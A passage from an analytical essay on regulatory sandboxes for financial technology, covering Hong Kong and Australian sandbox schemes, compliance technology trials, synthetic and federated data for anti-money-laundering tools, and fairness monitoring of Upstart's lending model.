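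The second group's main theme is using one AI system to check another's output, which the HKMA calls "AI vs AI". This could catch factual errors in far more documents than people could read. It is less suited to finding discrimination, because a model that marks down every applicant from one district is consistent, and a checker trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Automated checks could reduce protection if banks use them to justify fewer human reviews.

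In a circular accompanying the first report, the HKMA (2025) encouraged every bank to study the lessons. Sharing them reduces the chosen firms' advantage, since a bank that was not selected can copy methods that worked. The generative AI sandbox also raised the issue of bias, as a matter of good data preparation, but an applicant cannot tell from its published results whether the tools are fair.

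### Australia's licence exemption

Australia took a different approach when it opened its sandbox in December 2016, letting firms enter without individual approval. A firm notified the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms, waited 14 days, and could then offer certain services without a licence for up to 12 months. It had to meet standard conditions, including limits on customers' exposure, compensation arrangements, and rules on disclosure and conduct.

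ASIC's June 2016 proposal required each firm to have a sponsor, such as a non-profit industry association, that would turn away applicants likely to behave badly. ASIC dropped the idea after consultation because sponsors might confuse consumers, add costs and harm competition. Didenko points out that ASIC did not assign the screening to anyone else. ASIC could still end a test if the product turned out not to be innovative, although innovation was not among the conditions for starting one.

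Seven firms used the exemption in almost four years. Another 44 sent preliminary notices but did not qualify. One likely reason for the low uptake is that the exemption covered so few activities. Firms could advise on or distribute existing financial products and help customers arrange credit, but they could not issue their own products or lend.

Even this was too much for Choice, an Australian consumer group, which objected in 2016 to giving new financial advice businesses a "regulatory holiday" because the advice industry had already cost too many people money. Didenko remarks that the phrase also describes the position of the regulator, ASIC, because it had so little to do. Firms did not have to report during the test, and ASIC asked only for a short report at the end.

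### The enhanced sandbox of 2020

The government decided within a year that the exemption was too narrow, but the law to widen it did not pass until February 2020. By then, a royal commission had exposed widespread misconduct in Australian banking and financial advice. Senator Peter Whish-Wilson told parliament that such initiatives would be "like burley to sharks" (burley is bait that anglers throw into the water). The enhanced sandbox nevertheless opened in September 2020.

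| | 2016 exemption | 2020 enhanced sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Longest test | 12 months | 24 months |
| Notice to ASIC | 14 days | 30 days |
| Activities | Advice on existing products, distributing them, help with arranging credit | Also issuing payment products, crowdfunding services, and loans of up to four years |
| Tests of innovation and public benefit | None before the start | Both |
| Firms admitted | 7 | 19 |

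The total exposure of a firm's customers may not exceed A$5 million, and for certain products a single retail client's exposure may not exceed A$10,000. The same limits apply to every firm. Firms must also have compensation arrangements, such as professional indemnity insurance, and belong to the national financial complaints body. If ASIC does not respond to a firm's notice within 30 days, the exemption begins automatically on day 31.

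The reform did add some protection for customers. Firms now have to show that the benefits to the public outweigh the risks, and ASIC can end a test if it expects significant harm to customers or if the firm fails to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. But "fairly" is a general standard of conduct, and no rule requires a firm to compare how its product treats different groups, such as men and women.

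ASIC also doubted that it could use its new powers. In 2017 it told the government that it would not monitor or supervise unlicensed firms because it lacked the "capacity or capability". It suggested that the government consider removing its power to end tests, because consumers might think the power meant ASIC was supervising the firms. The power is a weak safeguard if ASIC is not monitoring firms, because it depends on ASIC noticing harm.

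### Didenko's case for individual approval

Didenko argues that Australia should have changed its sandbox model instead of expanding it. Most other countries approve firms individually, as Britain does. Australia combined an entry test typical of individual approval with a notice-based procedure, and Didenko thinks the combination has the disadvantages of both.

A firm must judge for itself whether it meets vague criteria such as innovation and net public benefit. If it gets a detail wrong, it must submit a new notice and wait another 30 days. Even a firm that ASIC has cleared quickly must wait until the notice period ends. ASIC receives no reports during the test, so if it decides to stop the test, it will probably rely on information from the original notice.

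Fixed conditions also require the regulator to predict which products firms will want to test. If the prediction is wrong, no firms will use the sandbox. A cautious regulator will tend to permit only well-understood activities, so it will learn little from the tests. Didenko therefore calls this kind of sandbox a "solution waiting for a problem".

Didenko's main example of a better approach is the restricted banking licence that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, introduced in 2018. The licence lasts up to two years. Applicants go through an individual review, report monthly, and have a formal progress review at least every six months. The authority never called this a sandbox, but Didenko argues that it fits the usual definitions better than ASIC's scheme does.

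The obvious objection to individual approval is that it takes far more staff time, which ASIC had chosen its design partly to avoid. Didenko accepts that the existing model saves money but does not think the savings justify the lack of supervision. He claims only that individual approval would solve the particular problems of this sandbox, not that it is always the best approach.

Later figures support one of his warnings. He had said that if ASIC really examined every notice, it would be untrue that firms did not need its approval. By the time of the Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), ASIC had received 103 applications and turned down 84. Firms therefore had to pass a real admission test, but without the individual conditions, guidance and supervision that usually come with one.

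### What the 2026 review found

Maha El Dimachki, who led the review, reported in May 2026. All 103 applicants were young businesses, and most wanted to offer payment services. ASIC rejected 48 because their information was incomplete, 22 because they did not manage risks adequately, and 14 because they were ineligible. More than half the refusals were for incomplete information, which suggests that a case officer or a conversation before the application could have helped many of these firms.

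ASIC once estimated that users of the enhanced sandbox "could be in the hundreds per year", but it admitted 19 in more than five years. El Dimachki considers this number comparable with those in other countries and warns against judging a sandbox by its numbers. The comparison holds for Singapore, whose main sandbox had accepted only 12 firms by the time Didenko wrote, but not for Britain, where the FCA has admitted many times more. Australia's acceptance rate of 18% is less unusual than the number of firms it admitted.

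Of the 16 firms that had left the sandbox, 12 appeared to have stopped operating. Only one had obtained its own financial services licence. Most of the others still operating became representatives of licensed firms, which is cheaper and faster. The review contrasts this with the share of the FCA's early firms that attracted investment, but a firm can raise money and still close. As with the count of failed British sandbox firms, there is no comparison group, so the closures do not prove that the sandbox harmed the firms' prospects.

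The sandbox did little to help firms get a licence. Time spent in it did not shorten a licence application, and ASIC's licensing staff did not consider how a firm had performed there. When the two years ended, a firm without a licence or a licensed partner had to stop. One industry body called the scheme a "bridge to nowhere", and another thought it would remain "commercially marginal" unless it led to a licence faster.

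ASIC also learned little. It asked participants for progress reports but received none, because they had no duty to provide them. It did not track what happened to firms afterwards, so nobody can say why so many closed. El Dimachki also found limited evidence that ASIC had a formal process for passing lessons from the sandbox to its other teams. She questions how well ASIC could monitor compliance and risks to consumers. Firms told her they valued the chance to test an idea cheaply, and some said that admission gave them "legitimacy" with clients and partners. Customers may therefore have placed more trust in these firms even though ASIC was not supervising them.

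The rules also excluded the institutions whose algorithms affect the most people. A company could use the sandbox only for services its licence did not cover, and a large bank's licence covers almost everything. The bank ANZ told the review that licensed firms already run controlled experiments outside the sandbox, usually under individual exemptions from ASIC. Australia therefore approved established firms' experiments individually, while start-ups got a standard package.

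El Dimachki in effect adopts most of Didenko's programme. She recommends keeping a general sandbox but repealing the 2020 legislation, so that ASIC can design a new scheme using its existing powers to grant relief. Firms would get conditions suited to their products, a case manager and a clearer route to a licence, and would have to report to ASIC. Licensed companies could also take part. She also proposes sandboxes for particular technologies, including AI, and a committee of officials and industry representatives to set priorities.

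Her recommendation on monitoring concerns outcomes for participating firms, such as how long they take to get a licence. Neither her recommendations nor the government's reply includes a proposal to measure how customers fared or whether outcomes differed between groups. That gap will matter more if the new sandboxes test the uses the government has in mind, which include AI-assisted financial advice and automated insurance underwriting, according to the Australian Treasury's *Financial Innovation Strategy* (2026). Automated underwriting determines who gets cover and at what price, so differences between groups are among the first things a regulator should check.

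The government accepted or supported all six recommendations in September 2026. In its *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (Australian Treasury, 2026), it promises to repeal the old law "through a future legislation prioritisation process" but gives no date. FinTech Australia, the industry association, welcomed the plan, though its chief executive said that "the test will now be implementation" (Bacudo, 2026, *Australia unveils Financial Innovation Strategy for fintech*). The old scheme was still running in late November, when an ASIC commissioner listed its administration among the regulator's current work in the speech *Better regulation for greater productivity* (O'Rourke, 2026).

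### When a cap should grow

Several groups told the review that Australia's exposure caps were too low. The Law Council of Australia called them "too restrictive to attract meaningful participation" from a broad range of innovative firms. This may well be true, but it is not obvious that a regulator should raise a cap because firms find it unattractive.

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model a developer who decides how far to take a new technology, in research or in scale of deployment, when the technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer learns about the technology along the way, but the regulator cannot observe what the developer has learned and does not know how quickly such learning is possible. Given the same beliefs about the technology, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, for example because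 some of the harm would fall on other people.

An invented example, based on one of the types of payoff in the paper, shows how this works. Let *μ* be the probability that the technology is beneficial and *l* the level of deployment. If the technology is beneficial, both sides gain *l*. If it is harmful, the developer loses e^*l*, while the regulator, who counts the harm to everyone, puts the loss at twice that. With no further information to come, the two would choose *l* to maximise

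developer: *μl* − (1 − *μ*)e^*l*

regulator: *μl* − 2(1 − *μ*)e^*l*.

The developer's best level is ln[*μ*/(1 − *μ*)], and the regulator's is ln[*μ*/(2(1 − *μ*))]. If both are 90% sure that the technology is beneficial, the developer wants a level of 2.20 and the regulator wants only 1.50. The regulator would have to be almost 95% sure to accept 2.20.

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns. Their answer resembles a sandbox. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, faces no extra charge for going further, and must stop at a hard cap. Below the cap, the regulator can let the developer decide when to stop, because if the developer is pessimistic enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want to stop too.

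The cap protects against what the economists call weak optimism. When the possible harm is rare but severe, such as a market crash, every month without a crash makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to satisfy a regulator with the same information. Without a cap, the developer can continue until the expected damage is very large. A tax that rises steadily with the scale of deployment does not reliably prevent this.

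When the regulator also learns, the best policy is to move the cap only when the regulator's own belief about safety changes, not when the developer becomes more confident. In the example, ignoring the fee, new evidence that raised the regulator's confidence from 90% to 95% would justify raising the cap from 1.50 to 2.25, and bad news would justify lowering it.

Australia's 2020 reform does not meet this standard. It doubled the length of tests and added riskier activities, including lending. Seven firms had used the first sandbox, and none had been required to report what happened. The government expanded the scheme to attract more firms, not because it had learned that the products were safe. Under the model, the expansion would be permissible if the 2016 limits had been stricter than ASIC's view of the risks required, but low demand alone does not show that they were.

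The caps have not changed since 2020, and the model gives some support for that too, because ASIC has received no reports that could have changed its mind. But a sandbox that gives the regulator no evidence can never justify a higher cap, so the reporting duty El Dimachki proposes is more important than the flexible limits she also recommends. If the limits were flexible but the information was poor, ASIC would have little basis for setting them except the firms' own confidence.

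Hong Kong comes closer to the model. The HKMA can agree different limits for each trial, and a bank can divide a trial into phases, so customer numbers could rise as evidence accumulates. But the HKMA does not publish what a bank must show before it moves to the next phase, so outsiders cannot tell whether trials grow because the HKMA has become more confident or because the bank has. The HKMA also needs enough expertise to form a view independent of the bank's, especially on generative AI, where much of the evidence comes from the banks.

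The model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that development cannot be reversed, whereas a firm can often compensate customers for losses in a small test. It also represents harm only for society as a whole, not for separate groups. A regulator could become confident that a lending product is safe on average and raise the cap, even though the product treats one group of applicants worse. To prevent this, the regulator could require evidence on outcomes for each group before raising the cap.

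A lender could have collected that evidence within Australia's caps. If every borrower borrowed A$10,000, the A$5 million total would allow 500 loans. At the approval rates in the invented lending example above, a lender would need more than 1,100 applicants to make that many loans, or about 570 from each of two equal groups. That is about twice the number needed for a good chance of detecting the gap in that example. But the lender would not have had to record its applicants' groups or send ASIC the results.

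## Sandboxes for compliance technology

Banks must watch payments for signs of money laundering, send figures to their regulators and keep up with rule changes. RegTech is technology that firms use for this work, and regulators can test it in a sandbox as they do products for customers. In an FCA programme, for example, Barclays tried a tool that tracked updates to the FCA's rulebook and matched them to the bank's own policies, as Sharecast reported in *Barclays tests regulation technology under FCA programme*. A RegTech tool can also monitor another algorithm, for instance by comparing a lending model's approval rates for men and women daily.

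Financial institutions use RegTech most often against money laundering and terrorist financing. This use makes up a third of the total, according to European Banking Authority figures cited in *The regulation of RegTech and SupTech in finance* (McCarthy, 2022), a legal study of Britain and the EU. A false alert from these tools can harm customers, because the bank may delay a payment, question them or close their account. Customers may never learn why, because US law, for example, forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them.

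### Barefoot's case for a RegTech sandbox

Jo Ann Barefoot, a former US bank regulator, heads the non-profit Alliance for Innovative Regulation (AIR). In *Banking needs a regtech sandbox*, an American Banker article, she explained that most federal bank regulators had avoided fintech sandboxes because they feared harm to consumers and lacked clear power to waive rules. She proposed that they start with compliance technology, which they could test "without touching a single consumer or suspending a single requirement".

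That is true of experiments with dummy data, which Barefoot recommends as a first step, but not of trials on customers' payments, which a bank must eventually run to find out whether the tool works. The bank then also worries that the new tool will expose failures in the old one. Banks had held back from trials for this reason, according to Finextra's *US regulators push for new technology to tackle financial crime*.

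In her 2016 *Letter of Comment White Paper on Responsible Innovation*, Barefoot urged the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to reassure those banks that it would not penalise well-intended innovation where standards were unclear. In AIR's *Regtech Manifesto* (2020), she called for a "safe space" in which companies could pilot compliance tools with the encouragement of bank examiners. She also proposed optional RegTech channels that would operate alongside the existing system until they were shown to work. Together, these proposals would let a bank run a new tool alongside the old one without being punished for what the new tool reveals.

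### A bank that discovers its own failures

Suppose a US bank runs a new payment monitor beside its old one for three months, and investigators check every alert. The figures are invented:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Flagged payments that investigators find suspicious | 40 | 70 |
| Suspicious payments that only this tool flagged | 5 | 35 |

The bank must deal with the 35 new cases at once. As the OCC explains in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), a bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it detects the relevant facts. The duty arises when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" a reportable offence, even if the tool was only on trial.

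The bank's liability for the old tool is less clear. The law requires a compliance programme to be "reasonably designed", not to catch everything. But the old tool missed 35 of the 75 suspicious payments the bank now knows about, and an examiner might conclude that the programme was deficient. The trial produced evidence of a gap that already existed. A competitor that uses the same tool but runs no trial has the same gap and a lower risk of being penalised, so a regulator that punishes the first bank gives the competitor a reason not to test its own tool.

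With complete immunity, a bank that had neglected its monitoring for years could escape penalties by starting a trial shortly before an inspection. Narrower immunity would cover only gaps that the trial revealed, and only if the bank reported the new cases on time and repaired its monitoring by a date in the sandbox plan.

Running both tools also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. The old tool found 40 cases and the new one found 70, including 35 that the old tool also found, so together they found 75. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the total number of suspicious payments is about 40 × 70 / 35 = 80, which means both tools missed about five. The true number is probably higher, since tools that learn from the same past cases tend to miss the same things. If the bank switched off the old tool, it would also lose the five known cases that only that tool found.

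### What American regulators have offered

In December 2018, five federal agencies encouraged such pilots in a joint statement. They said they would not necessarily take supervisory action if a pilot exposed a gap, and would not automatically consider a bank's existing system deficient because an AI system found more suspicious activity. These assurances closely match the invented case but leave the decision to the examiner. The law firm Davis Polk advised clients that the agencies were "not providing any safe harbors".

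One bank wanted software to write and file its reports on structuring without a manual investigation. Structuring means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a reporting threshold. The bank also asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for a "regulatory sandbox" in which the agency would have full access to the project but would not cite violations or impose penalties. The OCC accepted the automation, with conditions, and refused the sandbox, though it was willing to give early feedback.

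As safeguards, the bank had proposed that staff investigate if the customer had an earlier report on file, if the system raised any other kind of alert, or if the customer had recently moved money to or from certain high-risk countries. Staff would also check a sample of the automated reports for missing information. Because this review covered only reports the bank had filed, it could not reveal structuring that the software had missed, and its stated purpose did not include finding innocent customers.

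The OCC can now exempt banks from its suspicious activity reporting rules, a change made partly to support innovative compliance tools. It proposed the change in *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Report Requirements* (2021) and adopted it in the final rule of the same name (2022). But an exemption from reporting does not settle how the OCC will treat a failure that a trial uncovers.

Two federal proposals may bring a more relevant change. PYMNTS (2026) reported in April that they would alter when regulators can punish weak anti-laundering programmes. One is from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to FinCEN's New AML/CFT Rules* (Rimon, 2026), this proposal would limit major enforcement against banks with established programmes to "significant or systemic failures". It was still open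 to revision in May. Even under that standard, the invented bank would have to guess whether missing almost half of the known cases was "significant".

### TechSprints and rules written as code

The FCA largely avoided the liability problem by holding events where teams built prototypes on test data, away from the banks' own systems. It called the events TechSprints because "hackathon" sounded too much like computer crime. AIR's 2021 case study of the FCA, by former OCC chief counsel Amy Friend, describes how the TechSprints worked.

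The first, in April 2016, brought together 40 people from 10 organisations for two days. The teams received a large anonymised data set and built prototypes, including new ways to prove identity, to help people who struggled to get financial services. In the second, seven months later, about 100 people worked on regulatory reporting. They suggested turning the FCA's rulebook into text a computer could interpret, and letting the FCA pull data directly from firms.

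The FCA tested both ideas over two weeks in November 2017. Regulatory experts chose one reporting requirement for retail lending and worked with programmers to turn it into code that would find the necessary figures in a pool of test data and assemble the report. Lawyers and programmers did not always understand each other, and the first demonstration to senior officials failed. On the second attempt, the code produced a correct report in 12 seconds.

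This led to the Digital Regulatory Reporting project, in which the FCA and the Bank of England worked with Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and other banks. Estimates of the British banking industry's annual reporting costs ranged from £2 billion to £4.55 billion, so the potential savings were large. But according to McCarthy, after a second phase on mortgages and derivatives, the project team concluded that digital reporting suited some areas better than others and did not recommend an industry-wide launch. The Bank of England's 2021 plan for collecting data began with the more basic task of agreeing on common data standards.

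Code also makes a mistake in interpretation more serious. A bank that misreads a reporting rule gets only its own report wrong, but every bank that uses faulty official code makes the same error. Faster reporting also does not add information that the rule doesn't require. A lending report without applicants' sex or ethnicity cannot reveal unequal treatment, even if it takes only 12 seconds to produce.

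The FCA's Digital Sandbox, the online platform with data for early-stage firms, lasted longer. The FCA prepared for it with a "DataSprint", ran a pilot, and then made it permanent. It later added a version with more computing power for AI. This is the clearest case of adoption, but the FCA adopted a place to test tools, which does not show that banks use the tools firms built there. AIR, which helped run a TechSprint in 2019 and clearly admires the programme, did not examine whether consumers had benefited.

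### How synthetic data can mislead

Test environments need data, but banks cannot simply hand over their customers' payment records. One solution is synthetic data, artificial records that mimic real ones. A developer can train a generative model on real records and have it produce new ones with similar patterns, or write a simulation of customers who receive wages, pay rent and, in some cases, launder money.

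*Datadrevet antihvitvasking og svindeldeteksjon* (2026), a seminar presentation from the Norwegian research institute Norsk Regnesentral, reports that money laundering researchers rely heavily on simulated data because open data sets are scarce, and that it is unclear how relevant their results are. The developer of a simulation decides what laundering looks like, so a high score shows that the tool can find the patterns the developer built in, which may not be the ones criminals use.

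Synthetic data can also copy an old bias or conceal it. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, 1,000 of them born abroad. Its old system flagged 50 of the foreign-born customers (5%) and 90 of the others (1%), and all 140 were innocent. Synthetic data that accurately reproduces the patterns in these records will contain the same gap. If a developer then trains a new tool to treat the old flags as examples of suspicious behaviour, the tool will learn to flag foreign-born customers more often.

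A cruder generator might reproduce the share of foreign-born customers and the overall share of flags, but not the link between them. About 1.4% of each group would then be flagged: 14 foreign-born customers and 126 others. A fairness test on these records would not reveal that the system flags foreign-born customers five times as often as others in reality. The risk is especially high for small groups, because the generator has few examples to learn from. A regulator that supplies synthetic data should therefore compare it with the real records group by group, and banks should repeat any fairness test on real data before they use the tool.

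### Finterai and learning without sharing data

The Norwegian start-up Finterai wanted banks to learn from real payment data without pooling it. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, admitted the company to its AI sandbox in November 2021. The country's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, joined the parts of the project that concerned financial law (Finanstilsynet, 2022).

Each bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn reliably how to recognize them, according to Datatilsynet's *Finterai*. Each bank's system therefore flags far too many innocent payments, which staff have to check by hand. A model that learned from many banks could do better, but transaction records contain personal data that banks cannot freely share.

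Finterai's solution was federated learning, in which the model travels and the data stay where they are. In the standard version, every bank starts with the same model and trains it on its own transactions. It then sends back only the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it scores a payment. A coordinator averages them and returns the result for another round. If bank *k* has *n*ₖ records and arrives at parameters *w*ₖ, the shared model after each round is

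*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … ).

A bank with 900,000 records therefore has nine times the influence of a bank with 100,000. If the smaller bank serves a fishing town where people deposit a lot of cash in one season, the shared model may flag those normal deposits as suspicious. More data should reduce false alerts on average, but it could increase them for customers who are unusual in the combined data.

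Datatilsynet examined three legal questions and concluded that the banks would be controllers, responsible for the data processing, while Finterai would probably be their processor, acting on their behalf. If a customer complained, the bank could not pass responsibility to Finterai.

The second question was about data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs. Banks with riskier customers have to collect more, but a shared model works most easily if every bank supplies the same fields. Datatilsynet advised designing the system so that banks could wait to obtain personal data until they knew they would use it.

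The third was security. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a trained model to reconstruct the personal data it was trained on. Datatilsynet judged the risk low but hard to assess.

None of the three conclusions covers whether false alerts fall more heavily on some customers, and none includes a detection rate or a false-alert rate. The project is good evidence on how data protection law applies to federated learning, but it does not show that Finterai's model caught more launderers. The method would have allowed a fairness check, because each bank could count its false alerts by group and share only the totals. However, the check would have required information about customers' groups, which is in some tension with collecting as little data as possible.

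Norwegian banks have kept looking for ways to cooperate. Datatilsynet reports that Eika, an alliance of almost 50 local savings banks, found in a later sandbox project that current rules allow "some, but limited" data sharing. *Sandkassearbeidet med Finanstilsynet og Datatilsynet* (Hafsmoe and Bull-Berg, 2026) describes another project, which explored what payment providers may lawfully share to fight fraud. The member banks of the SpareBank 1 alliance already use a common machine-learning model, according to Norsk Regnesentral.

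### From sandboxes to "smart regulation"

The legal scholars Zetzsche, Buckley, Barberis and Arner, in *Regulating a Revolution* (2017), see sandboxes as a step towards a larger reform and list a lack of standardisation and transparency among their drawbacks. Under the "smart regulation" they propose, supervision would be automated and would burden each firm in proportion to its risk. Regulators would first digitise their systems, then build rules that use the data. Three of the four had argued in *RegTech and the Future of Financial Regulation* (2016), on the Oxford Law Blogs, that technology could make supervision "close to real-time".

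Continuous data would show whether a firm's results changed after it retrained its model, which a short test cannot do. It would also give regulators independent evidence for raising or lowering a cap. Australia's enhanced sandbox lacked such evidence.

Supervisors were far from having this system when Zetzsche and colleagues wrote, and progress has been uneven. By 2019 the Bank of England was receiving 65 billion data points a year from firms, yet a 2020 Financial Stability Board study, cited by McCarthy, found that Excel was the tool supervisors used most for data analysis. SupTech, the regulators' own version of RegTech, also includes more advanced systems. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, uses AI to detect market abuse, according to *The AI Revolution* (Maple, Szpruch and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute report with contributions from FCA staff.

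A supervisor's algorithm needs oversight too. If an algorithm that selects lenders for inspection overlooks a certain kind of discrimination, inspectors will visit other lenders and find other problems. Feeding those findings back into the algorithm won't make it better at detecting what it missed. Inspecting some firms at random would help expose this kind of discrimination. Independent auditors would also need access to the algorithm, and firms would need a way to challenge its results. McCarthy argues that sandboxes are useful but that only legislation can provide legal clarity about such systems.

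Vendors may also gain too much influence. If a regulator designs a reporting format around one company's product, competitors can in practice be forced to follow it. Barefoot warns against this kind of "vendor capture" in AIR's manifesto and favours open-source code and systems that work together. As a precaution, the FCA declined to endorse particular RegTech products and limited each company to two people on a TechSprint team.

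Barefoot proposes optional channels in which a supervisor would not need to examine how a company meets a standard, as long as the company's data prove that it does. This would spare firms a lot of paperwork, but it works only if the standard covers everything that matters. A bank could meet a target for detecting money laundering while wrongly flagging one group of customers far more often than others.

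### Who gets the false alerts?

The invented bank's trial shows how this could happen. Its new tool raised 1,430 false alerts, compared with 1,960 from the old one, so it seems better for innocent customers as well as for the police. Now suppose the bank divides the false alerts by group:

| False alerts | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants (100,000 payments) | 390 | 570 |
| Other customers (900,000 payments) | 1,570 | 860 |
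| Total | 1,960 | 1,430 |

Immigrants' payments were already about twice as likely as others' to trigger a false alert. With the new tool, they are six times as likely, even though the total number of false alerts has fallen by more than a quarter. This disparity is a realistic concern. *Digital Technology Risks for Finance* (Barefoot, 2020) lists immigrants and young people among the legitimate customers whom companies screen out in response to fraud, because their identities are harder to verify.

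A bank might reply that transfers to high-risk countries are a legitimate warning sign and that immigrants make more of them, which could justify some of the difference. The bank should still check whether another setting of the tool would find nearly as many suspicious payments with fewer false alerts for immigrants.

Maple and colleagues warn that if many firms rely on similar models or the same supplier, some groups could lose access to an entire market instead of a single institution. If one bank wrongly flags a customer, the customer can try another, but that helps little if both banks use the same model.

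The trials described here included few checks of this kind. In a TechSprint on mental health and money, people with mental health problems advised the teams and commented on their prototypes. Such feedback can show whether a tool suits its users, but not how its error rates differ between groups. The OCC's review of automated reporting focused on whether the bank would file complete reports and investigate riskier cases, and Datatilsynet's review focused on data protection. Because a bank must verify its customers' identities, it already knows their ages and often their nationalities, and could compare false alerts by age and nationality during a trial. Comparing them by ethnicity is harder, because banks often do not record it and would have to collect or estimate it.

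## A US test of fairness in algorithmic lending

Outside the mortgage market, American lenders usually do not know their applicants' race, but one innovation scheme led a lender to estimate it and compare results between groups. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, a Californian company whose software assesses applicants for personal loans.

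### The model and the letter

Banks make the loans, often selling them on to investors, and Upstart earns fees. Its model combines ordinary credit data with facts that most lenders ignore. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter to Online Lender Using Alternative Data* (2017) lists the school an applicant attended, the degree obtained and current employment. When Upstart applied for a second no-action letter, the model used more than 800 variables and had gone through nine major versions in six years (Upstart, 2020).

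The model estimates how likely each applicant is to default, or to repay early and so reduce the interest the lender earns. A pricing program turns these estimates into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan. If that rate is above the maximum at every bank for which the applicant is eligible, the applicant gets no loan. The risk estimates therefore determine both the price of a loan and whether the applicant gets one.

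Upstart wanted the letter because it was unsure how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending, applied to such a model. In the letter, CFPB (2017) staff said they had "no present intention" to recommend action against the model under that law. The letter lasted three years and covered only the model Upstart had described, and only for unsecured loans. It did not bind courts or other agencies, and staff could revoke it at any time.

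In return, Upstart followed a compliance plan that required it to test the model and report the results to the CFPB. The letter and the application were public, but the plan was confidential, so outsiders could not see how large a disparity had to be to require further analysis.

### Better than a conventional model, but for whom?

Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical conventional one that used only traditional application and credit data and no machine learning. The CFPB's 2019 *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, with average APRs on approved loans 16% lower. It approved about twice as many people with credit scores between 620 and 660. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to get a loan, and those with incomes below $50,000 were 13% more likely. Upstart later reported 44% more approvals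 for 2019.

Upstart ran all these tests itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them. Upstart also built the conventional model used for comparison, by approximating the variables that lenders with simple models use. A weak conventional model would make the gains look larger, and outsiders could not check it because they had neither the model nor the data. The comparison covered only people who had applied through Upstart, so a bank with different customers might see different results.

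Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and the CFPB reported no disparities that required further analysis under the plan. But similar percentage increases leave an existing relative gap between groups almost unchanged. Suppose the conventional model approved 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.80. If both rates rose by 27%, to 63.5% and 50.8%, the ratio would still be 0.80. Even if the Black approval rate rose by 29% and the white rate by only 23%, the ratio would reach just 0.84.

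The CFPB's test could not show this problem because it checked whether Upstart's model produced *greater* disparities than the conventional model. A model that reproduced the same disparities would pass. If the disparities were greater, Upstart had to check whether people with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate in each group.

### The dispute over colleges

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*. It concluded that, among applicants with similar finances, Upstart charged more to those who had attended a historically Black college or one with many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. Democratic senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, joined the Center in pressing Upstart to change.

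Upstart had grouped colleges partly by their incoming students' average admission test scores, but it now replaced the scores with graduates' income. Because pay also differs by race, it added a correction for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. The correction compares each college's graduate income with the average for its own kind of college. If graduates earned an average of $40,000 at these minority colleges and $50,000 at other colleges, a minority college at $44,000 would count the same as one of the other colleges at $55,000, since both are 10% above their group's average.

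Many colleges that the federal government classes as Hispanic-serving do not benefit from the correction, because it uses a higher threshold than the federal 25%. Nobody outside the company measured the correction's effect; the independent monitor tested the model only after the change.

Upstart and the two organisations agreed in December 2020 to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as that monitor. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the firm would look for adverse effects on protected groups and for less discriminatory models that kept their predictive power. It worked with Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and with Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS.

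### What the monitor found

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of four public reports, describes the method. The monitor used Upstart's estimates of applicants' race and national origin, which were based on surnames and places of residence. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% of being white counted as half a record in each group. Upstart inferred sex from first names and calculated age from dates of birth.

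The monitor then gave every applicant the same loan amount and term and calculated the adverse impact ratio. It treated a ratio below 0.90 as a gap large enough to investigate, which is a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. It did not adjust for credit scores, because a score can cause part of the gap and another model might rely on it less.

The approval ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants fell below 0.90 in early 2021 and in two later periods. Women had a smaller disadvantage, and their ratio stayed above that threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but these differences were below the monitor's threshold for pricing. The public reports do not give the exact approval ratios, so readers cannot tell whether the figure for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60.

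A ratio below 0.90 does not prove that a lender broke the law. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge" and attributed it to decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That inequity may explain the gap, but it does not show that the gap was unavoidable.

The monitor separately looked for close proxies, variables that help a model mainly because they stand in for a protected characteristic. Using one counts as intentional discrimination. The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It could not rule out proxies that the model forms internally by combining variables, which is a serious limitation for a machine-learning model that uses hundreds of variables.

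The monitoring did not cover marketing. If advertisements never reached certain groups, the approval ratio would not show it, because the ratio included only people who had applied.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Under the traditional disparate impact test, a lender whose model disadvantages a protected group must show that the model meets a legitimate business need. Even then, using the model is unlawful if an alternative would meet that need with less harm.

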